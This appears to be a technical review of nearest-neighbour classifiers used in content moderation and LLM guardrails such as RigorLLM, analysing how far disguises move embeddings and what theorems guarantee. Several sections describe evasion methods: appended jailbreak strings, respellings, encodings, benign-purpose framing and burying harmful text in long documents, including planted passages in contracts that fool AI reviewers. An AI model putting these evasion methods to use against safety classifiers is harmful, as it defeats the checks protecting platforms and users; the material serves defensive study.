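# Adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers in content moderation

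## Classifying content by its closest labelled examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier, often shortened to kNN, labels a new item based on the labels of the k stored examples most similar to it. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the rule in 1951. In content moderation, the items are posts, videos or messages to a chatbot, and the stored examples are earlier items that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A trained model called the encoder turns each item into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two items are.

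Platforms use the method mainly because they can update it quickly. Some designers also claim that it resists adversarial inputs, which are pieces of content deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them. They reason that a disguised threat is still a threat, so its closest stored examples should still be threats. Whether this works in practice depends on every step between the message and the decision, beginning with the encoder.

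### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder produces a vector called an embedding, which usually holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. For example, a detector for hateful Bengali memes described in *Retrieval Augmented Enhanced Dual Co-Attention Framework* (2026) uses 4,096. The individual numbers generally have no readable meaning. An embedding's position relative to others matters because similar items should lie close together.

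Engineers usually obtain this arrangement through contrastive training. They give the encoder pairs of items that belong together, such as an image and its caption, mixed with items that do not, and adjust its parameters until matching items end up closer than the rest. For an item i with a matching item p, a common loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

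where z stands for an embedding, zᵢ·zₚ is the dot product of two embeddings, and the sum runs over all the other items in the training batch, p included. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the closest wrong items count. The loss falls as the match takes a larger share of the sum.

A single encoder can cover several media. *Clipstral* (2026), for example, presents one for images, video and text in many languages. But this kind of training only specifies which items should be close, not which evidence supports the match. The *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026), on an encoder for the Chinese video app, notes this limitation in its own first training stage. Which items an encoder places close together therefore depends on its training pairs, and these need not follow any platform's rules. An encoder may place a cookery video near a threat because both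 show a man with a kitchen knife.

### Measuring distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, and equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In their tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, Cunningham and Delany (2020) explain that cosine similarity is popular for text because the length of a document makes no difference when the vectors are word counts. The similarity ranges from 0 to 1 for word counts, which are never negative, and from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) for embeddings, which can contain negative numbers.

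For vectors of length one, Euclidean distance d and cosine similarity are related by d² = 2 − 2·cos, so they rank the stored examples in the same order. Such vectors are common. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), developers intend contrastive encoders for cosine comparison, and several of these encoders already scale their output to length one. With these vectors, the choice of measure doesn't affect which examples count as neighbours, but it can still affect how much each neighbour counts.

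### From neighbours to a decision

Once the classifier has found the k stored examples nearest to a message, the simplest way to label the message is by majority vote. The share of these neighbours labelled "harmful" is called the neighbour probability of harm. This is only loosely a probability, because the proportion of messages scoring 0.8 that are actually harmful may not be 80%.

Suppose k = 5 and a new message has the following neighbours. The embeddings have length one, so each Euclidean distance corresponds to one cosine similarity.

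| Neighbour | Label | Distance d | Weight 1/d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.980 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.920 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.875 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.680 |
| 5 | harmless | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Two of the five neighbours are harmful, so the plain neighbour probability is 2/5 = 0.40. But those two are the closest, and many designers want closeness to count. An inverse-distance vote weights each neighbour by 1/d, which gives (5 + 2.5) / (5 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.25 + 1) = 7.5 / 11.75, or about 0.64. A platform that flags everything above 0.5 would therefore stop the message only if it used the weighted vote.

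Other weights give different probabilities. Cunningham and Delany also describe raising the distance to a higher power, which further reduces the influence of remote neighbours; with 1/d², the probability rises to 0.83. With their exponential alternative, e⁻ᵈ, it is 0.51. Weighting by cosine similarity gives 0.48, just below the threshold. The meme classifier in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) uses a variant of cosine weighting. It adds the similarities of hateful neighbours, subtracts those of the others and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. kNNGuard, which compares the internal vectors of a language model, uses inverse distance, according to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026). Inverse distance needs a special rule for exact copies, because their distance is zero and their weight would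 be infinite.

The threshold turns the probability into a decision. Lowering it raises the detection rate (the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags), but usually also raises the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that it flags). Where there are several kinds of harm, a designer can add up their probabilities and compare the total with a preset threshold, as *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does.

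Each stored example can also have its own similarity threshold. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. CaseLaw retrieves 16 stored cases for each post, but a case votes only if its similarity to the post reaches that case's threshold. Cases with only implicit signs of risk get stricter thresholds so that they don't cause innocent posts to be flagged. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. Increasing the number of retrieved cases from 4 to 16 raised recall on safe posts from 76% to 88%, while a further increase to 24 changed the results by at most two percentage points.

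### Updating the classifier without retraining

A conventional classifier stores what it has learned in its parameters, so to change its behaviour a platform has to collect labelled data, retrain the model and deploy it again. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the platform can add, delete or relabel a stored example, and the change takes effect at the next lookup. But lookups slow down as the collection grows, so large systems search for approximate neighbours.

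TikTok uses this property to moderate sudden harmful trends. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a few "seed" videos from a new trend. Human moderators supply some seeds, a clustering algorithm finds others in dense regions of the embedding space, and a third group is made up of seeds whose past matches were precise. The system compares each new upload with the seeds, and different similarity thresholds trigger different actions, from human review to restrictions on the video. In the offline evaluation, a video's score was its cosine similarity to the closest seed, with no vote among several neighbours and no comparison with harmless examples.

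The TikTok team trained its encoder on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with fine-grained labels, and treated videos with the same risk label as matches even when they looked different. On four moderation tasks, 69% to 89% of the encoder's top 200 results were correct, compared with 9% to 56% for CLIP, which learns without risk labels, on the same training data.

For the offline test, Liang and colleagues assembled 25 trends of 200 to 20,000 videos each and used 5% of each trend as seeds. They report three scores, each with a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with the detection rate at one threshold. AUROC covers all thresholds and equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. AUPRC summarises precision across all detection rates, and it drops more noticeably than AUROC when harmful items are rare and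 false alarms far outnumber them.

| System | F1 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.853 |
| Retrieval, visual encoder | 0.869 | 0.892 | 0.962 |
| Retrieval, visual and text encoder | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.996 |

These gaps are very large, but the retrieval system had seed examples from each trend, while the conventional classifier had not been trained on any. The test therefore measures the benefit of using a few fresh examples immediately, not which method would perform better if both had the same examples and time to train.

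In live use, adding retrieval raised the total number of moderation actions by 10.32% without significantly changing other key metrics. The team also manually checked three trends, with 141, 120 and 225 videos. Retrieval found between 96% and 100% of the videos and the classifier about 1% to 2%, but the check does not report how many harmless videos were also caught. TikTok could respond to a new trend within one day, compared with an average of five days for a new model version, and the cost of handling trends fell by more than 80%. The experiments did not isolate uploads altered to evade the system, so they do not show whether it is robust to them.

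Lu and colleagues tested a different kind of update, in which the rules change but the content stays the same. Their benchmark contains 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, sorted into four risk levels, and a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000. After the team updated the stored cases, average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and average recall (the share of each level's posts classified correctly) fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned language model fell from about 77% to 65% on both measures. Editing labels still takes work. Twenty expert moderators annotated the benchmark, and a platform that changes its rules has to find and relabel every stored case the change affects.

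### Tracing a decision to its neighbours

The other practical attraction is that a moderator can look up the examples behind a decision. CaseLaw keeps a written rationale with each stored case for this purpose. In an older study, *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging*, Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues (2021) took a Turkish comment and retrieved its ten nearest neighbours from a collection of English comments. The Turkish comment crudely tells someone to get lost and adds "I do what I want". Four of the neighbours were abusive and six were not. The closest abusive one had a similarity of 0.88 and the closest neutral one 0.83. An unweighted vote gives a 0.40 probability of abuse and weighting by similarity gives 0.43, so both wrongly clear the comment. A reader of the list can see why, because nearly all ten neighbours share the boast but only four share the insult.

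To correct such errors, the same researchers built kNN+, which replaces the vote with a second trained model. This model compares the message with each neighbour and learns how far the two agree. On Turkish comments, kNN+ reached an F1 of 85.0 (out of 100), compared with 66.0 for the plain vote and 81.2 for the best conventional model. On Spanish comments, the conventional model did better, scoring 64.2 against 61.2 for kNN+. The system could still use new neighbours without retraining.

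LaGoNN, introduced in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2024), moved further away from voting. It adds the label and distance of the nearest training example to the text of each new message, then passes the extended text to an encoder and an ordinary classifier. It was designed to reduce the expense of retraining whenever new slurs or false stories appear. On a set of insincere questions with the most lopsided mix of labels, LaGoNN's average precision was 38.4 out of 100, compared with 14.4 for a plain vote among three neighbours. Part of that gap may come from the measure, because average precision rewards fine ranking and three equal votes can produce only four different scores.

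Both systems have since been superseded. CaseLaw went back to counting votes and used learning to prepare the text instead. A trained model first rewrites each post as a structured record that keeps the risky phrases word for word. Much of the apparent weakness of voting had come from the text given to the encoder. In a test on 2,000 posts, with the same encoder throughout, the rewriting step raised precision on unsafe posts from 67.4% to 87.7%.

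### Adversarial inputs in moderation

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that resemble the original but change a model's prediction to suit the attacker. In moderation, the attacker is usually an ordinary user who re-edits a banned clip, respells a slur, or hides a forbidden chatbot request in a story. Research on images often limits the attacker to tiny pixel changes. A user posting a message has more freedom and can change every word, as long as the message keeps its meaning for its intended readers.

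The danger an attacker poses depends partly on what they can see. NIST calls an attack black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system except, perhaps, its answers to queries. Most users are in this position. They see whether a post stays up or a chatbot complies, but rarely a score, and they can try again. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model and its training data, which for a nearest-neighbour classifier would include the stored examples. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. The white-box category also covers adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence in use.

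Grey-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks, matter here because many encoders are public. For example, Lu and colleagues use Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which anyone can download. An attacker who knows which encoder a platform uses can run it themselves and measure how far each rewording moves a message's embedding, without alerting the platform.

Rewording a harmful message can get it past a weighted vote even if its nearest neighbours stay the same. In the example with five neighbours, suppose that a rewording increases the distances to the two harmful examples from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.6, and reduces the distance to the nearest harmless example from 0.5 to 0.4. The other two distances don't change. The message still has the same five neighbours with the same labels, so the plain vote is still 0.40. But the inverse-distance probability drops from 0.64 to 0.44, and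 the platform lets through a message it would have stopped.

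## Why a disguised message is expected to keep its neighbours

The rewording in that example got the message through by moving its embedding away from the harmful examples and towards a harmless one. Designers who expect a neighbour vote to resist disguises think such movements are usually too small to matter. Yuan and colleagues make this argument for RigorLLM, a guardrail (a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs).

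### RigorLLM and the argument from meaning

RigorLLM starts from stored examples in one harmless and 20 harmful categories. Its designers add artificial embeddings to the harmful categories because the collected examples cover the embedding space thinly. The system attaches a "safe suffix" to each incoming message, a string optimised in advance to counteract strings added by attackers. A language model then paraphrases and summarises the message. A neighbour vote and LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned for moderation, each score the message and its rewritten versions. RigorLLM averages each classifier's scores over all the versions, combines the two averages using a fixed weight, and then applies its threshold.

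The neighbour vote is there to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Yuan and colleagues reason that a jailbreak changes how the model responds but not what the message means, so the disguised message should stay close to the original in the embedding space. They offer this as an intuition, and cite earlier theoretical work for the robustness of neighbour votes. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

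1. Preservation: the disguise leaves the meaning of the message unchanged.
2. Closeness: the encoder places texts of like meaning close together.
3. Margin: a small shift in the embedding leaves the majority among the neighbours unchanged.
4. Labels: the neighbours' labels are right for this message.

If one of these fails, the vote may still be right, but the argument no longer explains why.

### How much movement a vote can absorb

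To state the margin premise exactly, let k be odd, so that a vote between two labels cannot tie. A harmful verdict then needs at least m = (k+1)/2 harmful neighbours, or three when k = 5. Let a be the distance from the message to its m-th nearest harmful example, and b the distance to its m-th nearest harmless one. The first label to reach m examples, counting outwards from the message, wins the vote, so the verdict is harmful exactly when a is less than b.

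Now suppose that a disguise shifts the embedding by a distance s. By the triangle inequality, no distance to a stored example can grow or shrink by more than s. So a becomes at most a + s, and b becomes at least b − s. The harmful verdict survives if a + s < b − s, which gives

s < (b − a) / 2.

If embeddings have length one, with a = 0.60 and b = 0.90, the shift must stay below 0.15. The distance d between two embeddings satisfies d² = 2 − 2·cos, so the cosine similarity between the original and the disguised text must exceed 1 − 0.15²/2, or about 0.989. This requirement is strict even though the gap between the two stored examples looks comfortable, with cosine similarities to the message of 0.82 and about 0.60.

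The same reasoning covers other thresholds. If a platform flags a message once t of its k neighbours are harmful, a belongs to the t-th nearest harmful example and b to the (k − t + 1)-th nearest harmless one. The reasoning does not cover weighted votes, which can change sooner, as in the earlier example.

The condition guarantees the verdict even in the worst case, so a larger shift will not necessarily change it. The margin shrinks at the full rate only when the embedding moves directly away from the harmful examples and towards the harmless ones. A disguise that moves the embedding in a direction unrelated to any stored example multiplies every cosine similarity by the same factor, so the neighbours stay in the same order. For example, a disguise with a similarity of 0.80 to the original would reduce 0.82 to 0.66 and 0.60 to 0.48. A clumsy disguise can therefore move a message a long way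 without affecting the vote, while an attacker who can measure embeddings may need only a short move in the right direction to change it.

The figure of 0.989 applies only to this example. Encoders differ in how widely they spread texts, so a platform would have to measure a, b and the shift with its own encoder. Published measurements come from many encoders and give only a rough idea of how far each kind of disguise moves a message.

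### Appended strings

Some jailbreaks add a string of characters to a request, often one that makes no sense to a human reader. The request itself stays intact, so the premise that the disguise preserves its meaning is fairly safe. The premise that the encoder places the disguised message close to the original is less certain, because it requires the encoder to give the added string little weight.

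Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and measured how far the embeddings moved. They grouped the encoders by how each represents word order. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and altered documents' embeddings when the insertion equalled 20% of the total content.

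| Method for word order | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary positions (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear biases (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Only the ALiBi encoders, with the text at the end, would meet the 0.989 condition. A similarity of 0.963 corresponds to a shift of 0.27, nearly twice the limit in the worked example. But there is no particular reason to expect placeholder text to move a message towards harmless examples, so many verdicts could stay the same despite shifts of this size.

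*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that supports that reading. Its guardrail caught all 60 harmful prompts with appended noise at a threshold of 0.25, giving them a mean harm probability of 0.79. It classified the embeddings by gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, so the result shows that the embeddings still carried signs of harm, but not that their nearest neighbours stayed the same. On the ordinary test set, gradient boosting caught 96% of harmful prompts and a vote among five neighbours caught 86%.

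Yuan and colleagues illustrate the argument with one prompt, a request in LlamaGuard's "Criminal Planning" category followed by an adversarial string. LlamaGuard gave it an unsafe probability of only 0.073, while the neighbour vote gave 0.938. Both numbers come from the same model, because RigorLLM uses LlamaGuard as its encoder, taking the vector that LlamaGuard computes at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. The string thus changed LlamaGuard's answer but left its internal vector among those of harmful examples.

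Adding the safe suffix raised the two probabilities to 0.202 and 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, the neighbour vote would need at least 49% of the weight for the combined score to flag the prompt without the suffix, but only 37% with it.

In another example, Yuan and colleagues used a guardrail that shows the retrieved neighbours to a language model instead of counting their labels. The neighbours correctly pointed to misinformation, but the model still misclassified the message.

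These examples fit the argument, but the designers chose them as illustrations. The strings in their tests also came from attacks meant to change other language models' answers. An attacker who targeted the neighbour vote would look for a string that moves the embedding, and Yuan and colleagues accept that strong adaptive attacks might succeed.

### Altered spelling

A misspelt threat usually means the same to its readers, but an encoder may not place it close to the correctly spelt version. Encoders process text as tokens, and a misspelling can replace a common token with an unrelated one or break a word into fragments.

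*Prototype Transformer* (2026) includes measurements for seven kinds of small edit, with 500 sentence pairs for each. The last column below converts each mean similarity into the distance between embeddings of length one.

| Edit | Mean cosine similarity | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or capitals | 0.983 | 0.18 |
| Spelling variant (color, colour) | 0.956 | 0.30 |
| Contraction (cannot, can't) | 0.895 | 0.46 |
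| Abbreviation (Doctor, Dr.) | 0.894 | 0.46 |
| Word ending (singular, plural) | 0.881 | 0.49 |
| One to three synonyms | 0.828 | 0.59 |
| One-character typo | 0.775 | 0.67 |

None of these averages meets the 0.989 condition, and a single-character typo moves the embedding more than replacing up to three words does. The true averages may be even lower, because the researchers discarded pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or less. But the example sentences are very short, so one word makes up a large part of each. The same typo in a long post would probably move the embedding less.

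A typo also has a large effect on the internal vectors of language models, which RigorLLM uses as embeddings. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo that hit one neighbouring key rotated a model's vector at the affected word by 43° to 56° on average. By comparison, the average angle between different prompts was 34.6°, and the margin in the worked example allows a rotation of less than 9°. But these rotations occurred at the misspelt word, so the change may be much smaller for a classifier that uses only the last token's vector.

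For longer texts, *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) deleted every tenth character, capitalised letters at random, or replaced vowels with digits. It tested whether encoders placed these versions closer to the original than a summary, and the summary closer than versions with shuffled words or sentences. Five commercial encoders scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1. These scores are hard to interpret, because the paper defines the calculation in two different ways and a document with shuffled sentences keeps much of its content. They do show that these encoders often do not rank texts by similarity of meaning.

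An extreme form of respelling encodes the whole message as a string of letters and digits that readers have to decode. Ahmed and colleagues caught only 7% of harmful prompts in one standard encoding, but they caught all 100 after adding a step that decodes such text before it reaches the encoder. Platforms can therefore restore a disguised message's closeness to its neighbours if they can recognise and undo the disguise.

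### Rephrasing

Contrastive training often uses paraphrases as matching pairs, so encoders should handle rephrasing better than any other disguise. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested this on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. They had a language model paraphrase the sentences, then measured again how well the encoders' similarity scores correlated with the human ratings. The correlation (maximum 100) fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average, depending on the encoder. On one dataset the average fall was 10.5 points.

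The losses are modest, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since a judge model rated them 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. But a correlation measures whether an encoder ranks pairs correctly, not how far each embedding moves. It also averages over paraphrases, while an attacker can try many and keep the one that works.

Changing the format of a message can have a greater effect. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. With an existing guardrail as the encoder, a text's nearest neighbour was another version of the same case only 3% of the time. Contrastive training on matched versions raised this to 43%. These figures understate how often a neighbour vote would succeed, since the neighbours need only have the right label, not come from the same case. But they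 show that closeness across formats depends heavily on the training pairs.

Rephrasing can also make a message less likely to keep its neighbours when it changes the apparent purpose of a request. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 harmful prompts framed as harmless tasks, such as research or teaching. Their mean harm probability was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for prompts with appended noise, and the guardrail missed all 60 at its usual threshold. The paper reports that a threshold of 0.03 caught every one, but it also puts most of their scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so it is doubtful that this threshold would work.

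A message's stated purpose is part of its meaning. An encoder that moves a request's embedding when the stated purpose changes may therefore be representing the text correctly, even if that purpose is false.

### Harmful text buried in harmless text

Burying a harmful passage in a long, harmless text more directly challenges the expectation that a disguised message keeps its neighbours. The passage keeps its meaning, but the message as a whole is now mostly about something else, so a good encoder should move its embedding away from the original neighbours.

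Lee and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a text's sentence embeddings explained about 88% of the variation in its full embedding. This suggests a simple model. Give the harmful passage a weight p and the harmless text a weight 1 − p, and suppose that their embeddings have length one and a cosine similarity of zero. The similarity between the whole message and the harmful passage alone is then

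p / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

With p = 0.8 the similarity is 0.970, close to what Lee and colleagues measured at the end of a document for two of their three groups of encoders. It falls to 0.707 when p = 0.5 and to 0.11 when p = 0.1. It stays above 0.989 only if the harmful passage has at least 87% of the weight. Real passages are usually somewhat similar to each other, so actual embeddings would move less, but a short passage in a long document would still be far outside the margin.

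The position of the passage also matters. For one OpenAI encoder, *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.87 between a whole text and its beginning, compared with 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Lee and colleagues removed half of the sentences from the middle of documents and still found a median similarity of 0.95. If an embedding barely changes when so much text is removed, it may also barely change when a threat is added in the same place, although the same stability helps against appended strings.

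Tests of other detectors show the same weakness. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) describes an experiment with passages planted in legal contracts to manipulate AI reviewers. Guardrails that would flag these passages on their own flagged them as little as 2% of the time inside a contract. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. Neither experiment used a neighbour vote, but a vote over one embedding per message has the same problem. A platform can embed each passage separately, but this requires more lookups and gives every message more chances to cause a false alarm.

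### Harmless questions about harmful topics

The premise that neighbours share a label can fail even without a disguise, as with the cookery video that lands near a threat. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program uses violent vocabulary, and a question about recognising a poison shares a topic with one about using it. If a platform has stored mainly harmful examples on a topic, a harmless question about that topic will have harmful neighbours.

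In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in classifiers that read a language model's vector at the last token, as RigorLLM's neighbour vote does. They replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged nearly all the original prompts as harmful, but also 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions to remove the typical form of an instruction, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary.

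These classifiers drew a boundary between the two groups instead of counting neighbours, so the rates do not transfer directly to nearest-neighbour classifiers. But the results suggest that the vectors group prompts partly by form and vocabulary, which would also affect a vote among neighbours.

A message cannot be labelled by topic alone. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each containing a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. They tested language models' responses and did not measure embeddings, but their sets show that an encoder for moderation must separate requests that differ only in intent while keeping paraphrases together.

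These two aims can conflict. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a sentence about grant funding. A light paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while a version with "not" added, which reverses the meaning, had a similarity of 0.98.

Suppose that two opposite sentences should receive different labels, and the vote labels both correctly. Each sentence's margin is the distance its embedding can move in any direction with a guarantee that the label stays the same. The two margins cannot add up to more than the distance between the sentences, because otherwise some point in between would need both labels. A similarity of 0.98 means a distance of 0.20, so at least one margin is 0.10 or less. The harmless change of wording moved the embedding by 0.28, so no choice of stored examples can guarantee that both sentences keep their correct labels under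 a rewording that moves them that far.

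## What has been proved about neighbour votes

The margin calculated for one message can't be used to judge how large margins are in general. For a general result, Yuan and colleagues cite *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018), which studies neighbour votes as the number of stored examples grows. With a small, fixed k, the vote loses all its robustness wherever labels are uncertain, whereas with a very large k it becomes as robust as the best possible classifier. RigorLLM has too few stored examples for the large-k result to apply.

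### Robustness radius and astuteness

The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest point that f labels differently:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

In the earlier example with a = 0.60 and b = 0.90, the guarantee of (b − a)/2 means the robustness radius is at least 0.15. Because x is an embedding in a neighbour vote, the radius measures how far the embedding has to move to change the vote. The theorems do not limit how far an encoder moves the embedding when a user changes a word.

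A large robustness radius is only useful if the label is correct. A classifier that labels every message harmless has an infinite radius at every input. Wang and colleagues therefore also define astuteness, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that have a robustness radius of at least r. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 messages correctly, and 70 of those 90 have a radius of at least 0.15, its astuteness at that radius is 0.70. Like accuracy, astuteness can be misleadingly high when harmful messages are rare. If 2% of messages are harmful, the classifier that labels every message harmless has an astuteness of 0.98 at every radius.

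The standard of comparison is the Bayes optimal classifier, a hypothetical classifier that uses the true probability η(x) that a message with embedding x is harmful. It flags the message if η(x) is at least 1/2. No classifier that uses only the embedding can be more accurate. Labels are uncertain wherever η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, which can happen because moderators disagree or because the encoder has dropped the detail that would settle the question.

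### Small k and uncertain labels

Theorem 3.1 covers a fixed k, such as 5, as the number of stored examples n grows. If the label at a point x is uncertain, η is continuous around x, and the examples are spread out instead of piling up on single points, then the probability that the robustness radius at x exceeds any fixed distance ε > 0 converges to zero.

To prove this, Wang and colleagues look for two points close to x with opposite verdicts. They mark out m small balls within ε of x, none of them overlapping. Once n is large enough, each ball almost certainly contains at least k stored examples, so the k nearest neighbours of each ball's centre lie inside that ball. No two centres share a neighbour, which makes the labels of the different groups independent. If every label in the area has a probability of at least q of being harmful, then a given group is unanimously harmful with probability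 at least qᵏ. The chance that none of the m groups is unanimously harmful is at most

(1 − qᵏ)ᵐ.

This tends to zero because k is fixed while m can be made as large as necessary. The same reasoning also gives a group whose labels are all harmless. Two points within ε of x therefore receive opposite verdicts, and one of those verdicts must differ from x's label.

An attacker needs only a majority of the neighbours to be labelled harmless, not all of them. Suppose k = 5 and 90% of the labels in some area are harmful. Five random labels then have a harmless majority with probability 0.0086, so 350 separate groups, or fewer than 2,000 examples, give a 95% chance that at least one group would clear a harmful message. With k = 51, the probability drops to about 2 in 10 trillion, and no real collection contains enough separate groups for this to matter. The theorem applies to both values of k because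 it describes the limit, but in collections of realistic size the danger comes from small values of k.

A classifier can come fairly close to the best possible accuracy and still change its verdict after a tiny movement of the embedding. In the same area, a vote with k = 1 is correct whenever a message and its nearest neighbour have the same label, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The best possible accuracy there is 0.90.

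### Where labels are certain

The result reverses where every label is certain. Theorem A.2, in the appendix of the same paper, applies to a harmful message x and every point x′ within a distance r of it. Each x′ is the centre of a ball just large enough to hold a share p of all messages. If all these balls contain only messages that are certain to be harmful, then with enough stored examples the k nearest neighbours of every x′ fall inside its ball, and the vote is unanimous. The robustness radius at x is then at least r with high probability, even for k = 1.

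This is the paper's closest match to the intuition behind RigorLLM that a disguised threat stays close to other threats. An unmistakable request for help with a crime might meet the condition if the encoder keeps such requests well away from harmless ones. But the theorem requires complete certainty. If even 1% of the labels in an area are wrong, Theorem 3.1 applies again, although the decline is slow because, with k = 5, a group has a wrong majority only about once in 100,000 cases.

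The theorem also requires a large collection of examples. Wang and colleagues give an explicit number that is sufficient, which exceeds 10²⁰ for 4,096 dimensions, k = 5 and p = 1%. That bound is very loose, and solving the inequality behind it more carefully lowers it to about 250 million. A vote may well be robust with far fewer examples, but this proof does not show it.

### Large k

Theorem 3.3 removes the need for certainty by letting k grow with the collection. It requires

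k ≥ C₁ √(d n log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ,

where d is the number of dimensions, C₁ is a constant, and δ sets the acceptable chance of failure. Δ is the amount by which η must stay clear of 1/2 in the area around a message. If the condition holds, the vote has a robustness radius of r at every message whose surroundings are clear enough out to that distance. As n grows, Δ can shrink towards zero, and the vote becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is. Where that classifier is fragile, because harmful and harmless messages lie close together, the theorem promises nothing better.

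The proof requires such a large k because an attacker can choose where to put the embedding. The labels must therefore be representative in every group of neighbours the attacker could reach, not just among the neighbours of a typical message. The number of possible groups rises steeply with the dimension.

RigorLLM shows how demanding the condition is. Its encoder, LlamaGuard, produces vectors of 4,096 numbers. Yuan and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 1,080 harmless questions and 1,129 examples from two moderation datasets, or about 2,500 items in total. With all constants set to one and natural logarithms,

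k ≈ √(4,096 × 2,500 × 7.82) ≈ 9,000.

This is more than three times the number of examples available. With one million stored examples, k would have to be about 238,000, so nearly a quarter of them would vote on each message. A majority would require about 119,000 harmful neighbours, so a platform with fewer harmful examples stored could never flag anything.

Setting the constants to one understates both figures, because dividing by Δ, which cannot exceed 1/2, at least doubles them. Theorem A.4, a more technical version, gives enough of the constants to calculate a minimum size for the collection. In 4,096 dimensions, the required k exceeds n for any collection of fewer than about 18 million examples.

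The proof cannot give a guarantee for a collection this small. With 2,500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, any group of k examples is the complete set of nearest neighbours of some point, unless the examples happen to line up in a special way. If the collection contains k harmless examples, some point therefore has only harmless neighbours. That point may be far from any real message, but the proof has to control every group at once, including groups that only a very distant embedding could have as its neighbours.

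Wang and colleagues call this k "too high to use in practice" and propose pruning the stored examples instead. They leave open whether the vote needs so many neighbours.

### How fast k has to grow

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) helps to answer that question by proving that k only needs to grow faster than log n, while its share of the collection shrinks towards zero.

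The target is an ideal classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest area where one label is more likely than the other. It is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier, and its robustness radius at a message is at least half the distance to the nearest area with the opposite label. The radius can therefore be large for clear-cut messages and small for borderline ones. No equally accurate classifier can have larger robust regions around every message. Even this classifier cannot have a large radius at messages with opposite labels that the encoder places close together, such as the sentence about grant funding and its negation.

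The groups in the proof of Theorem 3.1 help explain why log n is the dividing line. An area with n examples contains roughly n/k separate groups, and the chance that a group has a wrong majority falls roughly as e⁻ᶜᵏ. Here c is about 0.51 where 90% of labels agree, but only 0.02 where 60% do, and it approaches zero as labels approach an even split. If k is a fixed multiple of log n, there is always some area near the even split where c is so small that the number of groups grows faster than the chance of a wrong majority falls. If k grows faster than log n, wrong majorities eventually disappear from any area with a fixed c.

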